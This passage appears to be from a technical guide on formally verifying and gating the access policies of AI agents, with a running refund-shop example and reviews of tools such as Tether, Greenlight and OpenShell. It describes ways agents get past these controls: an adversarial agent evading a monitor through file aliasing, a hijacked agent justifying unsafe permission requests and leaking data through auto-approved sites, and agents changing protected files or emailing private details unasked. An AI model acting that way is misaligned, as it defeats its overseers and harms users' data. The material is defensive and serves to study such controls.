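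Tether attaches labels to files and to the agent's context (the text its model has processed). In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a public report but not a sensitive list of servers. It uploads the report, overwrites the report with the list, and repeats the upload. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the list also copied its label. The label would follow the data through any number of temporary files. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, which keeps a history of events but doesn't label files, so its rules can trace data only through a fixed number of copies.

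Tether also checks the policy before deployment. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants about it for sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context. The confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the context takes the highest label of anything the agent has read. The core of the proof is a short induction:

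1. The context starts with a label no higher than Sensitive.
2. Tether sorts everything a command does into 11 types of action, and only two of them can raise the context's label: reading a resource and receiving data from the network.
3. The rules refuse both if the source is Secret, so a context that is at most Sensitive before an action is at most Sensitive afterward.

The full theorem also tracks the data itself, independently of the labels, so it rules out any sequence in which a secret loses its label and then reaches the agent.

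A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks them and rejects any that are invalid. If the model can't find a proof, it searches for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant, up to a set budget. Either a proof or such a sequence must exist, but the model may find neither, which leaves the invariant unproved.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. They compared it with Claude Code's automated reviewer, using Claude Sonnet 5, both with the reviewer's default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

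| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Claude Code reviewer, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Claude Code reviewer, with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could observe and model every action, so it excludes attacks that used databases or background programs. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to judge the content. Stricter rules could block databases and background programs entirely, but they would hinder some ordinary work.

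The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs. They set the labels for each environment without using any information about the attackers' tasks, but a policy written by someone who had not seen any of the runs might do worse.

Most of the false alarms were at least debatable. In 50 of the 74, the agent had changed a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 came from commands that search every file in a folder. When such a command opened a secret file, Tether treated the agent as having read it.

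The proofs cover Tether's 11 types of action and depend on Tether recognizing those actions correctly. In early tests against an agent that tried to get around it, 40% of attacks succeeded, partly because Tether missed some ways of giving one file two names. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded, though this was tested on only ten tasks.

Tether couldn't enforce the shop's daily limit because its conditions can compare labels and check whether something is on a list, but can't add numbers. Sistla and colleagues leave counters to future work.

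### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight at its annual conference on 1 December 2026. The service covers everything from writing rules to enforcing them, and by default it denies access to every tool and network destination. According to Pogorelec, a team chooses which connections to allow and gives a language model material for drafting the rules, such as business procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls.

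Greenlight then searches the draft for conflicts and unapproved access, including permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as the shop's tier change and refund. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. For example, the shop could see how many of last month's refunds a proposed daily limit would have stopped.

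Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent, so the agent can't change them. The team can later supply records of the agent's activity, and Greenlight will propose updates for approval. Developers use the service through the coding tools Kiro, Claude Code and Codex, and can start by typing "govern my agent".

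The most detailed outside assessment is in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese report with comments from two industry analysts. Frank Dickson of Dickson Research points out that AgentCore already enforced rules outside the agent. In Dickson's view, Greenlight adds a search through possible orders of tool calls before the rules take effect, and rules that depend on what has already happened in a task.

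Dickson also describes the limits in AWS's documentation:

- **Tools' reports.** The analysis assumes that tools did what they reported. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the mistake.
- **Missing facts.** Greenlight doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information.
- **Spelling.** A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings, which is the same gap as `email` and `Email` in R6.
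- **Inconclusive checks.** Some questions produce no answer.
- **Other routes.** A check of permissions applies to the runtime and gateway the team names. It doesn't establish that the agent can't reach another gateway.

A result from Greenlight can therefore be conditional, and Dickson advises teams to verify each condition. For the shop, one condition would be that `ProcessRefund` reports every refund it pays, and another would be that the agent has no other route to the payment system.

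The other analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda of Infotech, asks what happens when an agent tries something nobody wrote a rule for. Default deny blocks an unapproved tool, but not an unexpected use of an approved one. Bellamkonda also notes that AWS has published no terms for moving rules to another company's product. Greenlight doesn't yet handle several agents working together, though this is planned, so it doesn't address cases where the support agent uses the billing agent's authority.

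### Claims that rest on AWS's word

AWS makes stronger claims for Greenlight than the published evidence supports. An AWS director told Millward that the service provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This is plausible for calls that pass through a gateway, which can apply a rule to every one, but it does not cover calls that take another route or rules that permit too much. AWS's main claim in its Chinese press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent* (PR Newswire), is that agents always stay within their set boundaries. That is true only under the conditions in AWS's documentation.

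AWS also claims that Greenlight examines every possible order of calls. It is unclear from the press reports whether this means an exhaustive search of a finite model, a proof by induction or a search up to some maximum number of calls. A search that stops after five calls would miss the six small refunds that break the shop's daily limit. A customer evaluating the preview could test for such a cutoff by giving Greenlight a rule set whose shortest violation takes 50 calls.

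A proof covers every scenario in the model from the start, but tests are still useful for finding out whether the model matches the real tools. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, gives an inaccurate account in which proofs make repeated testing unnecessary. The article summarizes AWS as promising that a policy shown to hold in one scenario will hold in all of them.

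The launch coverage includes no timings, error rates or count of the defects Greenlight has found. Most of the customers it names describe plans to use the service. Delta Air Lines intends to verify that its agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending rules. Presidio, a technology consultancy, has experimented with an early version. Rule sets as large as LoanLogics's would be a much harder test than Cedar's published examples, the largest of which has 15 rules.

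## Checking every change to the policy set

A solver's result applies to one version of the rules. Once somebody raises a refund limit or connects another tool, earlier proofs no longer cover the policy set. The shop can make the check part of its release process by putting rule changes through the same steps that software teams use for code. A developer submits a proposed change (a pull request), a server runs automatic tests on it, and a colleague reviews it before it goes live.

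### The order of the steps

For a policy set, the gate has five steps:

1. Validate the rules against the current schema.
2. Run the queries for dead, redundant and failing rules.
3. Prove the invariants and search for escalation chains.
4. Compare the proposed set with the one in force.
5. Release the change, request approval or block it.

Validation comes first because the symbolic compiler accepts only type-checked rules. The defect queries come before the invariants because a broken rule can make an invariant true for the wrong reason. For example, the invariant "No Gold customer gets a refund of 100 dollars or more" holds for the shop's original rules even if R2 has the wrong limit, because R3 stops every Gold refund. The comparison comes late because a person often has to read it, and there is little point in doing so if the version still needs repair.

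A team can build this gate with Cedar's symbolic compiler library (Cedar, 2025). Each query has a second version that returns a counterexample, and the library's sample program runs that counterexample through Cedar's ordinary engine to confirm the decision. The gate should do the same, because the check takes almost no time and gives the reviewer a request to replay.

The Cedar Analysis command line needs less programming. AWS calls it a reference implementation and recommends it for learning, exploration and proofs of concept, so a company that relies on it for releases will probably need to add its own checks.

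### What each result should lead to

A gate that blocks on every finding stops useful work, and one that only warns stops nothing. The shop could divide the results like this:

| Result | Response | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fails validation | block | nobody |
| A rule's condition is impossible, or forbids cancel a permit | block | nobody |
| A forbid can fail on a request that a permit covers | block | nobody |
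| A permit is redundant | request approval | the tool's owner |
| A forbid is redundant | warn | not needed |
| An invariant fails | block | the invariant's owner |
| The new set is more permissive, or incomparable | request approval | the tool's owner |
| The new set is less permissive | warn | not needed |
| The two sets are equivalent | release | not needed |

The owner should be whoever is accountable for the damage, such as the payments manager for `ProcessRefund`. Authors shouldn't approve their own changes. An exception should cover one finding, give a reason and expire on a set date. AgentCore's lenient mode accepts every finding at once, which makes it much coarser than such an exception. AWS's *CreatePolicy* recommends the strict mode for production and the lenient mode only for people who understand and accept the findings.

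An exception to an invariant should be written into the invariant itself. If the shop decides to let its agent email a delivery company, the owner can add that company's domain to the list in the invariant, and the solver can prove the new version. Skipping the check instead would also let through email to any other domain that isn't on the list.

Some changes are safe to make before the gate finishes. In Cedar, adding a forbid or deleting a permit cannot make the gateway allow a request it refused before. If the agent starts leaking addresses at night, whoever is on call can forbid `SendEmail` immediately and run the gate afterward. At worst, customers won't get their emails.

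### Comparing two versions

Suppose a developer investigates why Gold customers never get refunds. R3 forbids refunds under 500 dollars. The developer concludes that its author meant "over 500" and changes `<` to `>`. A test refund of 50 dollars to a Gold customer now goes through. The defect queries also return fewer findings, because R3 no longer cancels R2 or R5. The only finding left among the refund rules is that R5 repeats R4.

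The comparison uses the two "implies" queries described earlier. If "old" stands for what the current set allows and "new" for what the proposed set allows, the solver searches for old ∧ ¬new, a request that the change would start refusing, and for new ∧ ¬old, a request that it would start allowing. There are four possible outcomes:

| Newly refused request | Newly allowed request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
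| none | none | equivalent |
| none | found | more permissive |
| found | none | less permissive |
| found | found | incomparable |

For the change to R3, both searches find an example, so the new set is incomparable with the old one. The first search might find a 600-dollar refund to a Platinum customer, and the second a 50-dollar refund to a Gold customer.

One example in each direction doesn't show how far the change reaches. The refund rules compare the amount only with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, so the decision can change only around those numbers. The gate can evaluate both versions at each limit and one dollar on either side of it, for a Gold customer, a Platinum customer and one with neither tier. Those 36 requests are enough to work out the whole effect:

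| Refund | In force | Proposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 1 to 99 dollars | deny | allow | newly allowed |
| Gold, 100 dollars or more | deny | deny | none |
| Platinum, 1 to 499 dollars | deny | allow | newly allowed |
| Platinum, 500 dollars | allow | allow | none |
| Platinum, 501 to 1,000 dollars | allow | deny | newly refused |
| Platinum, over 1,000 dollars | deny | deny | none |
| Neither tier, any amount | deny | deny | none |

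The developer has fixed one fault, but Platinum customers now lose their larger refunds. The defect queries don't detect this second fault because the new R3 cancels only part of R4.

The better correction from earlier forbids only Gold refunds of 500 dollars or more. It allows the same new refunds and takes none away, so the result is "more permissive". A gate that blocked every more permissive change would block this correction too, so such changes need approval instead, as the table above shows.

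People often misjudge whether a change loosens or tightens the rules. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. This loosens the rule, because orders of 50 to 200 items that contain limited-edition products now get the discount. In a forbid, adding a condition to the `unless` clause would tighten the rules.

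Cedar Analysis prints a table with a row for each combination of principal type, action and resource type. In the discount example, it marks `ApplyBulkDiscount` as more permissive and `ProcessRefund` as equivalent. For the change to R3, it would mark refunds as incomparable and the shop's other three tools as equivalent, so the reviewer would know to look at refunds. AWS's demonstration of the `compare` command puts the file with the new version first, and a script that swapped the two files would report every widening as a narrowing.

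### AgentCore's own check

AgentCore analyzes the whole policy set each time somebody creates or updates a rule. According to AWS, it first validates the rule against the schema for all gateways associated with the policy engine, the container that holds the rules. If a rule permits a tool that doesn't exist, validation fails with a message that no associated gateway defines that action.

AgentCore first gives the rule the status `CREATING`, then later changes it to `ACTIVE` if it accepts the rule or `CREATE_FAILED` if it rejects it. A release script has to keep requesting the status until it is final. If it stopped after the first response, it could record a success for a rule that AgentCore later rejected.

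Adding rules one at a time can also cause trouble halfway through a change. Suppose the shop has corrected R3 and wants to replace R4 with two permits, one for Platinum refunds up to 100 dollars and one for 101 to 1,000. While R4 is in place, each new permit is redundant, and the strict mode could reject it. If the shop deletes R4 first, Platinum customers can't get refunds above R5's limit until the second permit is active. A team that has already run its own gate on the finished set can more confidently use the lenient mode for the steps in between.

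A policy set can have no conflicts, redundant rules or impossible conditions and still permit far too much. Raising R4's limit from $1,000 to $100,000 introduces none of these faults, so a check for them would not detect the change. The shop should compare the old and new versions itself before it sends the new rule to AgentCore.

After that, a team can try the change on live traffic. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a count of the requests on which a trial rule would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero over a representative period, enforcing the rule is unlikely to disrupt current traffic. A separate count records requests that AgentCore evaluated only in part, and when it is high, a zero in the first count is weaker evidence.

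A trial suits an added rule better than a replacement, because AgentCore evaluates each trial rule together with all the active rules. In a trial of the new R3, the old R3 would still be active. The log would show the Platinum refunds over 500 dollars that the new version refuses, but not the smaller refunds that the change makes possible, because the old R3 would block them until someone removed it.

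AWS's sample command for a trial rule uses the lenient mode, and its sample command for enforcing the rule later changes only the enforcement setting. The shop should run its own gate again when it enforces the rule, since other rules may have changed during the trial.

### Many small changes

Suppose the shop raises R4's limit by 50 dollars every month. Each change looks harmless compared with the previous version, but after a year the limit has risen from 1,000 to 1,600 dollars. The shop can prevent this kind of drift by also comparing each version with a fixed reference.

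IAM Access Analyzer offers such a comparison for AWS's own access policies. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes three custom checks, all built on Zelkova. One looks for access that a reference policy doesn't grant, another for access to listed actions or resources, and the third for public access. The reference can be the previous version or a permanent limit on access. In one of AWS's published samples, the reference allows everything except changes to the access policy of one sensitive storage unit. Any policy that allows those changes fails the check, so the reference serves as an invariant.

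AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a release pipeline that runs the first two checks. In its example, a developer submits a change that lets a server pass on a privileged role, which the reference policy denies because it can lead to privilege escalation. The change also adds `dynamodb:Delete*`, which covers `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, an action on the sensitive list. A text search for "DeleteTable" would miss this because the wildcard doesn't name the action. Both checks fail, and the pipeline posts the results as a comment on the pull request.

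The pipeline keeps the reference policy and the list in a storage unit separate from the developers' repository. The shop should likewise store its invariants separately, where the people and agents who edit the rules can't change them. Otherwise a single pull request could loosen a rule and weaken the invariant that would have caught the change.

These checks report one failing statement at a time, so a developer may have to fix and rerun several times. They also use only the policies supplied to them, so they can't determine whether an account belongs to a particular organization. The check for new access doesn't detect lost access. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* passes any change that grants no new access, so an equivalent check at the shop would pass a change that took away every Platinum refund.

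### Timeouts and inconclusive results

Solvers sometimes reach no answer, and tools differ in how they report this. Access Analyzer fails the check when it can't determine whether a policy grants new access, so a failure means only that the policy might grant it. A person has to look at the statement to find out.

Google's verifier for CEL reports the uncertainty separately. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announced it on 18 August, gives AI agents that write policies as a reason for building it, because an agent can fit a rule to the existing tests and still get other cases wrong. The verifier uses the solver Z3 to check whether two expressions are equivalent, whether an expression is always true, and whether a policy satisfies an invariant. One example starts with a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. An agent shortens it to

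`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new version allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier returns "Violated" with a request from outside production as the counterexample. Adding parentheses around the two port tests changes the verdict to "Verified".

The third verdict, "Inconclusive", covers cases such as a possible violation that depends on a custom function the verifier has no model for. Google says that reporting these cases separately means every reported violation is real and helps avoid stopping a release over a false alarm. Allowing a release after an inconclusive result is reasonable for a check on style or redundancy, but it is risky for an invariant about customer data, because a script that blocks only on "Violated" would release a policy that nobody has shown to be safe.

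The verifier also lets users limit how deeply it examines nested data, to control how much computation a check takes. A team should record that limit with the result, since the result may not hold for data nested more deeply.

The gate should handle an inconclusive result according to the query. If the shop can't find out whether R5 is redundant, a warning is enough. An undecided invariant should block the release. In a comparison, the gate should assume the worse outcome for whichever search failed, so if the search for newly allowed requests times out, the change needs the same approval as a widening.

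When a query times out, a developer can often get an answer by splitting it. For example, the solver can check a question about all refunds separately for Gold customers, Platinum customers and everybody else, and the three proofs together cover the original question. Allowing more time, switching solvers or replacing a complicated text pattern with a list of permitted values may also work. If nothing works, the owner can accept the change after testing the likely boundaries, but should record that the property is unproved.

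Small errors in the fallback can undo all this. normalform-ai's *approval policies*, the documentation for a small tool that approves or rejects programs automatically, states that the fallback is always to ask a person. But if the prover fails while evaluating a rule, the tool skips that rule. As described, if a rejection rule failed, a later approval rule could still match and approve the program without asking anyone. Cedar has the same weakness when a forbid policy fails to evaluate. A safer design would send the request to a person as soon as a rejection rule fails.

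### When the tools change

An agent's access can grow even when the rules stay the same. For example, the broad permit at the insurer described earlier covers any tool the insurer connects. AWS's *PolicyEngine* explains that AgentCore generates the schema from the gateway's list of tools, so connecting a tool also changes the schema.

Comparing the rules before and after wouldn't reveal this, because Cedar's `compare` command takes two policy sets and one schema, and two identical sets are equivalent under any schema. The gate should therefore also run whenever the tool list changes, and use the "denies all" query on each new tool. If the query fails, the rules already allow some calls to that tool, and the tool's owner should approve those calls before it goes live.

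Renaming a tool can also open a gap. If the insurer renames its tool for claims summaries, the forbid that stops policyholders from using it no longer matches, while the broad permit still does. Validation catches this because the forbid now refers to a tool that doesn't exist, but only if somebody runs validation before the new name takes effect.

Changes to a tool's arguments are harder to catch. Suppose `ProcessRefund` gains an optional currency argument. R4 still permits amounts up to 1,000, but that may now mean 1,000 pounds instead of dollars. Every rule still passes validation, and every old proof about the number still holds. The shop would need a new invariant that every refund is in dollars, and a person has to notice that it's needed. A gate can help by showing the owner each new or changed argument and requiring them to confirm that the existing limits still make sense.

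### Permissions an agent requests while working

Some changes come from the agent itself. In OpenShell, an agent whose network request is refused can propose a narrow rule to allow it. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the manual version, in which a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects each proposal. The developer can give a reason for a rejection, such as that the rule should be limited to one folder, and the agent can use it to draft a narrower proposal. NVIDIA sensibly tells reviewers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as background, since a hijacked agent could write a convincing explanation for an unsafe rule.

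An OpenShell developer, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, proposed letting the policy prover approve some of these requests. The gateway adds the proposed rule to the current policy, runs the prover on the result and keeps only the findings that are new. There are four kinds:

- The agent could reach the special network addresses where cloud machines often hand out credentials.
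- A program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect, such as `ssh`, could reach a host for which the agent has a credential.
- A program could use a credential at a host it couldn't reach that way before.
- A program could perform a new type of operation, such as writing, at a host where it already uses a credential.

If the checks produce any findings, the proposal goes to a person for approval. If there are none and the operator has turned on automatic approval, the gateway approves the rule in about a second and records that it did so. Approval is manual by default. A colleague reviewing the software noticed that it accepted the misspelled setting "autom" and silently treated it as manual. This was safe because a person still had to approve each rule, but the operator would not have known about the error, so the developer made the software reject unknown values.

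In a demonstration, a Codex agent requested permission to download a public file, and the gateway automatically approved the request. The agent then requested permission to write a file to GitHub with a credential, and the prover sent this request to review. The request listed only the program `curl`, but the finding listed Codex as a second program that would gain access. The demonstration's script approved the write in place of a person, and the run took 74 seconds.

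The design calls an empty list of findings "provably safe under the model", but this covers only the four kinds of finding, three involving a credential and one involving special addresses. An agent influenced by an attacker could still propose access to an ordinary website that needs no credential, get approval within a second, and send the site any customer data in the sandbox. Automatic approval in this form suits an agent that handles nothing confidential.

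By November 2026, the prover also checked permissions against a boundary set by the organization. If the permissions exceed the boundary, the prover outputs a concrete example of an action they allow outside it, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. A boundary that lists the permitted hosts would stop the request for the attacker's website. It would also make approvals easier to delegate, because an agent could receive any permission inside the boundary and none outside it.

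### Too many warnings

The gate's first run will report the cancelled R2, the redundant R5, the email gap and the tier chain. If all of these block releases, the shop can't change even an unrelated rule until it has fixed everything, and somebody will probably switch the gate off. A more workable start is to record the existing findings, give each an owner and a deadline, and let only new findings block releases, much as OpenShell's prover does.

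This has a drawback if the gate matches old findings only by name. Once the shop corrects R3, an agent that promotes a customer to Platinum can pay refunds of 1 dollar or more, whereas the minimum was previously 500 dollars. The gate would treat this as the same finding, although it now covers more refunds. The comparison with the old version still shows the newly allowed refunds, so the payments manager should know about the open chain when approving them.

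brenner-axiom's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that NVIDIA's security testers saw developers approve risky actions without reading them when there were too many to review, which matches the evidence from coding agents. AWS suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and inspect the others more closely. The shop could automatically approve equivalent versions, leave warnings about redundant forbids for a monthly review, and interrupt somebody only when a change widens access.

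Reviewers will also catch more mistakes from an example, such as "A Platinum customer can no longer get 600 dollars back", than from a changed line of Cedar, where it is easy to miss that a `<` has become a `>`. The shop could test its reviewers' attention as Anthropic did with users of Claude Code, by occasionally inserting an obviously bad change.

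## What a passed check does not show

Suppose the shop has corrected R3, deleted R5, rewritten R7 and forbidden changes to the tier. The gate now returns no findings, and the solver proves every invariant. The agent could still do damage, because the rules may differ from what the shop wanted, or a permitted call may do something the rules don't account for.

### Drafting rules from plain language

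Many teams won't write Cedar by hand. In AgentCore, an administrator can describe in English which tools the agent may call and under what conditions, and a language model drafts the rules. AWS checks each draft in a feedback loop, first with the validator and then with the solver, as described earlier, and uses any errors they find to guide a correction.

Suppose a manager asks for R4 by typing "Platinum customers can get refunds of up to 1,000 dollars". Here are six wrong drafts and what the loop would do with them:

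| Condition in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| the customer's `level` is Platinum (the field is called `tier`) | the validator rejects it |
| the tier is both Gold and Platinum | the solver reports an impossible condition |
| the amount is at most 1,000 or more than 1,000 | the solver reports that it allows everything |
| the tier is Platinum and the amount is at most 10,000 | passes |
| the tier is Platinum and the amount is under 1,000 | passes |
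| the amount is at most 1,000 | passes |

The solver can't reject the last three because the manager's sentence is not part of the formula. The solver only determines whether a rule allows no requests, all requests or something in between. A 64-bit number can hold about 9.2 quintillion positive limits for Platinum refunds, and all of them would pass, though only one is right. The later analysis of the whole set would give a clue about the last draft, because that draft makes R2 redundant, but none about the two wrong limits.

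AWS reports that this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the generated rules but gives no figure. The *NOMOS* counts given earlier don't measure that improvement, because they come from comparing drafts with the tools' names and arguments. That comparison would miss a draft that set a limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000.

A team can measure the accuracy of its drafting model with the "equivalent" query. Someone who knows Cedar writes a few dozen rules by hand, the model drafts the same rules from their English descriptions, and the solver compares each pair. This comparison is stricter than reading the drafts because it finds any difference, even if it affects only one request. It also shows whether the model's mistakes tend to loosen or tighten the rules.

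A model's accuracy on each rule needs to be very high before a team can rely on it for a large set. If a model got each rule right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight of the shop's rules right 66% of the time, and all the rules in a set of 50 right only 8% of the time.

Some errors come from the English wording that the model translates into rules. Natural language is too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure, according to the AWS article that describes the loop. For example, "up to 1,000 dollars" could apply to each refund, each order or each day. The model has to pick one reading, and the finished rule doesn't show that there were others.

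Other intended rules are never given to the model. Frank Dickson, one of two analysts who assessed Greenlight for CBINEWS, notes that most companies keep their policies in folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions. Shashi Bellamkonda, the other analyst, adds that security, legal, communications and finance staff all have to agree on the rules. Finance can set a refund limit, but an instruction such as "use good judgment with upset customers" needs a person to interpret it. A model that translated it into Cedar would have to supply its own definition of "upset".

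### When a proof repeats a mistake

Formal verification can rule out unintended authorizations only where somebody has stated the intention. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook of AWS says the company most fears an agent that looks correct but has a subtle gap in its policy, which authorizes something its designers never intended. He says formal verification eliminates this risk, but Dickson is more accurate in saying that mathematics can prove a rulebook is consistent, not that it is the right one.

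Verification practitioners make the same objection. Wayne (2026), who teaches the specification language TLA+, writes in the newsletter *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which a few short prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 produced a formal description of an Anthropic software library and 16 fixes for bugs in it. They accept that the bugs were real, but a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so the exercise did not establish that the library was correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

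A model could write the invariants as well as the rules, but then it may make the same mistake in both. If it misreads a refund limit of 1,000 dollars as 10,000 dollars, it will put the wrong limit in both the permit and the invariant, and the solver will prove the invariant despite the error.

An invariant is useful as a check to the extent that its errors are independent of the errors in the rules. Suppose each is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 400, and even then the solver will often detect that they disagree. If one misreading causes both errors, both will be wrong in about one case in 20. The problem is worse when the drafting model is also the model the rules will govern, because whatever causes it to handle a request wrongly may also cause it to get the limit on that request wrong.

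A model with access to the code may write safety properties that simply describe what the code does, and proving those properties establishes nothing about safety. Moon and Varshney faced this problem in *Containment Verification*, because Claude models wrote both the safety properties and the proofs about an agent framework. They hid the framework's code from the models during the property-writing step and provided only a description of the framework's interface and a template for the kind of property required.

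The comparison of the two arrangements used two small agents. For an agent that reads files, the properties were nearly the same either way, although the model given the code added some details from it. The second agent retrieved documents to answer questions, and its actions didn't match the fields in the template. The model without the code used one of the template's fields as a stand-in and wrote a meaningful property about it. The model given the code identified the mismatch and left the field empty. The safety property then required every item on an empty list to be acceptable, which is true whatever the agent does.

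Both versions passed three automatic quality tests. These required the specification to be well formed, and the proof to fail when the software removed most of its content or inserted a plausible error. Moon and Varshney conclude that the tests are necessary but not sufficient, and propose another that looks for properties with nothing to check. Four runs on two agents are too few to establish how often this happens. The runs without the separation used 25% to 56% more tokens than those with it.

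The shop can apply that last test to its own invariants by using the solver to look for an allowed request of the kind each one restricts. If the solver can't find any email that the rules allow, "every allowed email stays in-house" is true only because the rules block all email.

### Checking a draft against other evidence

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to have someone other than the model write the invariants. The payments manager can state the refund limits before seeing the draft, since a person who reads "at most 10,000" first may accept it. This doesn't help if the manager and the model rely on the same outdated document.

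A manager who doesn't write logic can review example requests instead. The solver's first answer may be an unremarkable one, such as a refund of 37 dollars, which both the right rule and the wrong one allow. The shop should ask for the point where the decision changes:

allowed(Platinum, *a*) ∧ ¬allowed(Platinum, *a* + 1)

With the rules the shop wants, the only solution is *a* = 1,000. With the wrong draft, it is 10,000, and the manager sees "A Platinum customer can get back 10,000 dollars without approval". For Gold customers, the solution is 99. A shop worried about approval fatigue can first ask the manager for the largest acceptable refund, then show the solver's answer only if the two differ.

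Replaying past calls against the draft is better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. The replay shows each legitimate refund the draft would refuse, but if no customer has ever asked for more than 900 dollars, limits of 1,000 and 10,000 give identical results on the log. A log that also records the requests staff turned down is more useful, because a draft that would allow them is probably wrong. Zhou and Zhang similarly say that an evaluation of an agent should cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the ones that occurred.

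### Hazard analysis as a source of requirements

All these methods start from something the shop already wants to check. Hazard analysis is a way to find requirements that nobody has thought of. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. STPA looks for harm that arises when parts of a system interact, even if no single part has failed.

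Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the reason in the subject line. There is no attacker. The user has agreed to move the meeting, but the agent sends the email without asking.

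The analysis works from people to requirements. Here it is for the calendar agent and for the shop:

| Step | Calendar agent | Shop's support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | the user and other people at the meeting | the customer, other customers and the shop |
| What do they value? | the user values privacy | other customers value privacy |
| What could they lose? | colleagues learn a medical detail | a stranger learns what they bought and where they live |
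| What behavior would cause that? | the agent puts an event's private details in an email | the agent looks up somebody else's order |
| What should the system require? | emails omit private information unless the user authorizes it | the agent looks up only the orders of the customer it is serving |

R1 violates the shop's new requirement because it permits every order lookup. The earlier queries missed this because R1 isn't dead, redundant or contradictory, it doesn't depend on data that could be missing, and nobody had written an invariant about whose orders the agent may read. AWS lists this risk among the things that can go wrong with a retailer's agent. The shop can repair R1 by permitting a lookup only when the order's owner is the logged-in customer, with the gateway supplying both names. The solver can then prove that the requirement holds.

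Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a rule that software can enforce. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data, which says that no email may contain details private to anyone other than its recipient. A second requirement, that everyone at a meeting hears about changes, becomes a rule about order, which says that an email to each person must directly follow each change. A gateway like the shop's can enforce only the first kind, because it can refuse a call but can't make the agent send an email it has forgotten.

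The two requirements are also in tension. One cautious way to protect privacy is to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent usually has to list them to find the scheduling conflict, so this would also block most of the notifications. Hazard analysis is useful partly because it shows people such tensions before anyone writes a rule.

To test the approach, the researchers modeled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyzer searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. When the agent had no policy, the analyzer quickly found private data leaking into an external email. With the policy and its confirmation steps in place, the analyzer found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. These are early results for one small agent, and the search did not cover longer sequences. They show that requirements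 from a hazard analysis can be checked, but not how many hazards such an analysis misses.

The method also depends on the agent having a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues concentrate on agents built for one task because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements. The shop's agent, with four tools, is a good candidate for this method.

### Sending every call through the gateway

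Even correct rules have no effect on a call that bypasses the gateway. AWS describes AgentCore's enforcement as covering all tool traffic routed through the gateway, so full coverage depends on the shop's network sending every tool call that way. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access at the moment of use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies it to each tool call, in place of a broad credential that the agent receives at the start and keeps. The review also cites research showing that tool servers often have wide access to the machines that host them, so the shop has to consider what its tools can reach as well as what its agent can.

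Querying the eight rules can't establish complete mediation, because they don't describe the network. To establish it, the shop should block all network traffic from the agent except to the gateway. AWS has used automated reasoning to check network configurations too. The shop should also keep passwords for the payment system out of the agent's environment. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out approved requests itself, so the agent has no credentials to present to a service directly. The payment system can also refuse any refund that doesn't come from the gateway.

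The shop can detect a failure of these measures by comparing the refunds in the payment system with the gateway's log. Each refund should have a matching "allow" in the log. A refund without one means that something can issue refunds without going through the gateway.

### Proving that the software enforces its limits

A check of the rules also assumes that the software around the model applies them correctly. Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, enforces three limits: the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. In their proof, the model can at every step choose any of the four kinds of action that the framework accepts.

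The proof compares a simple, abstract description of the system with a detailed model of how the framework operates.

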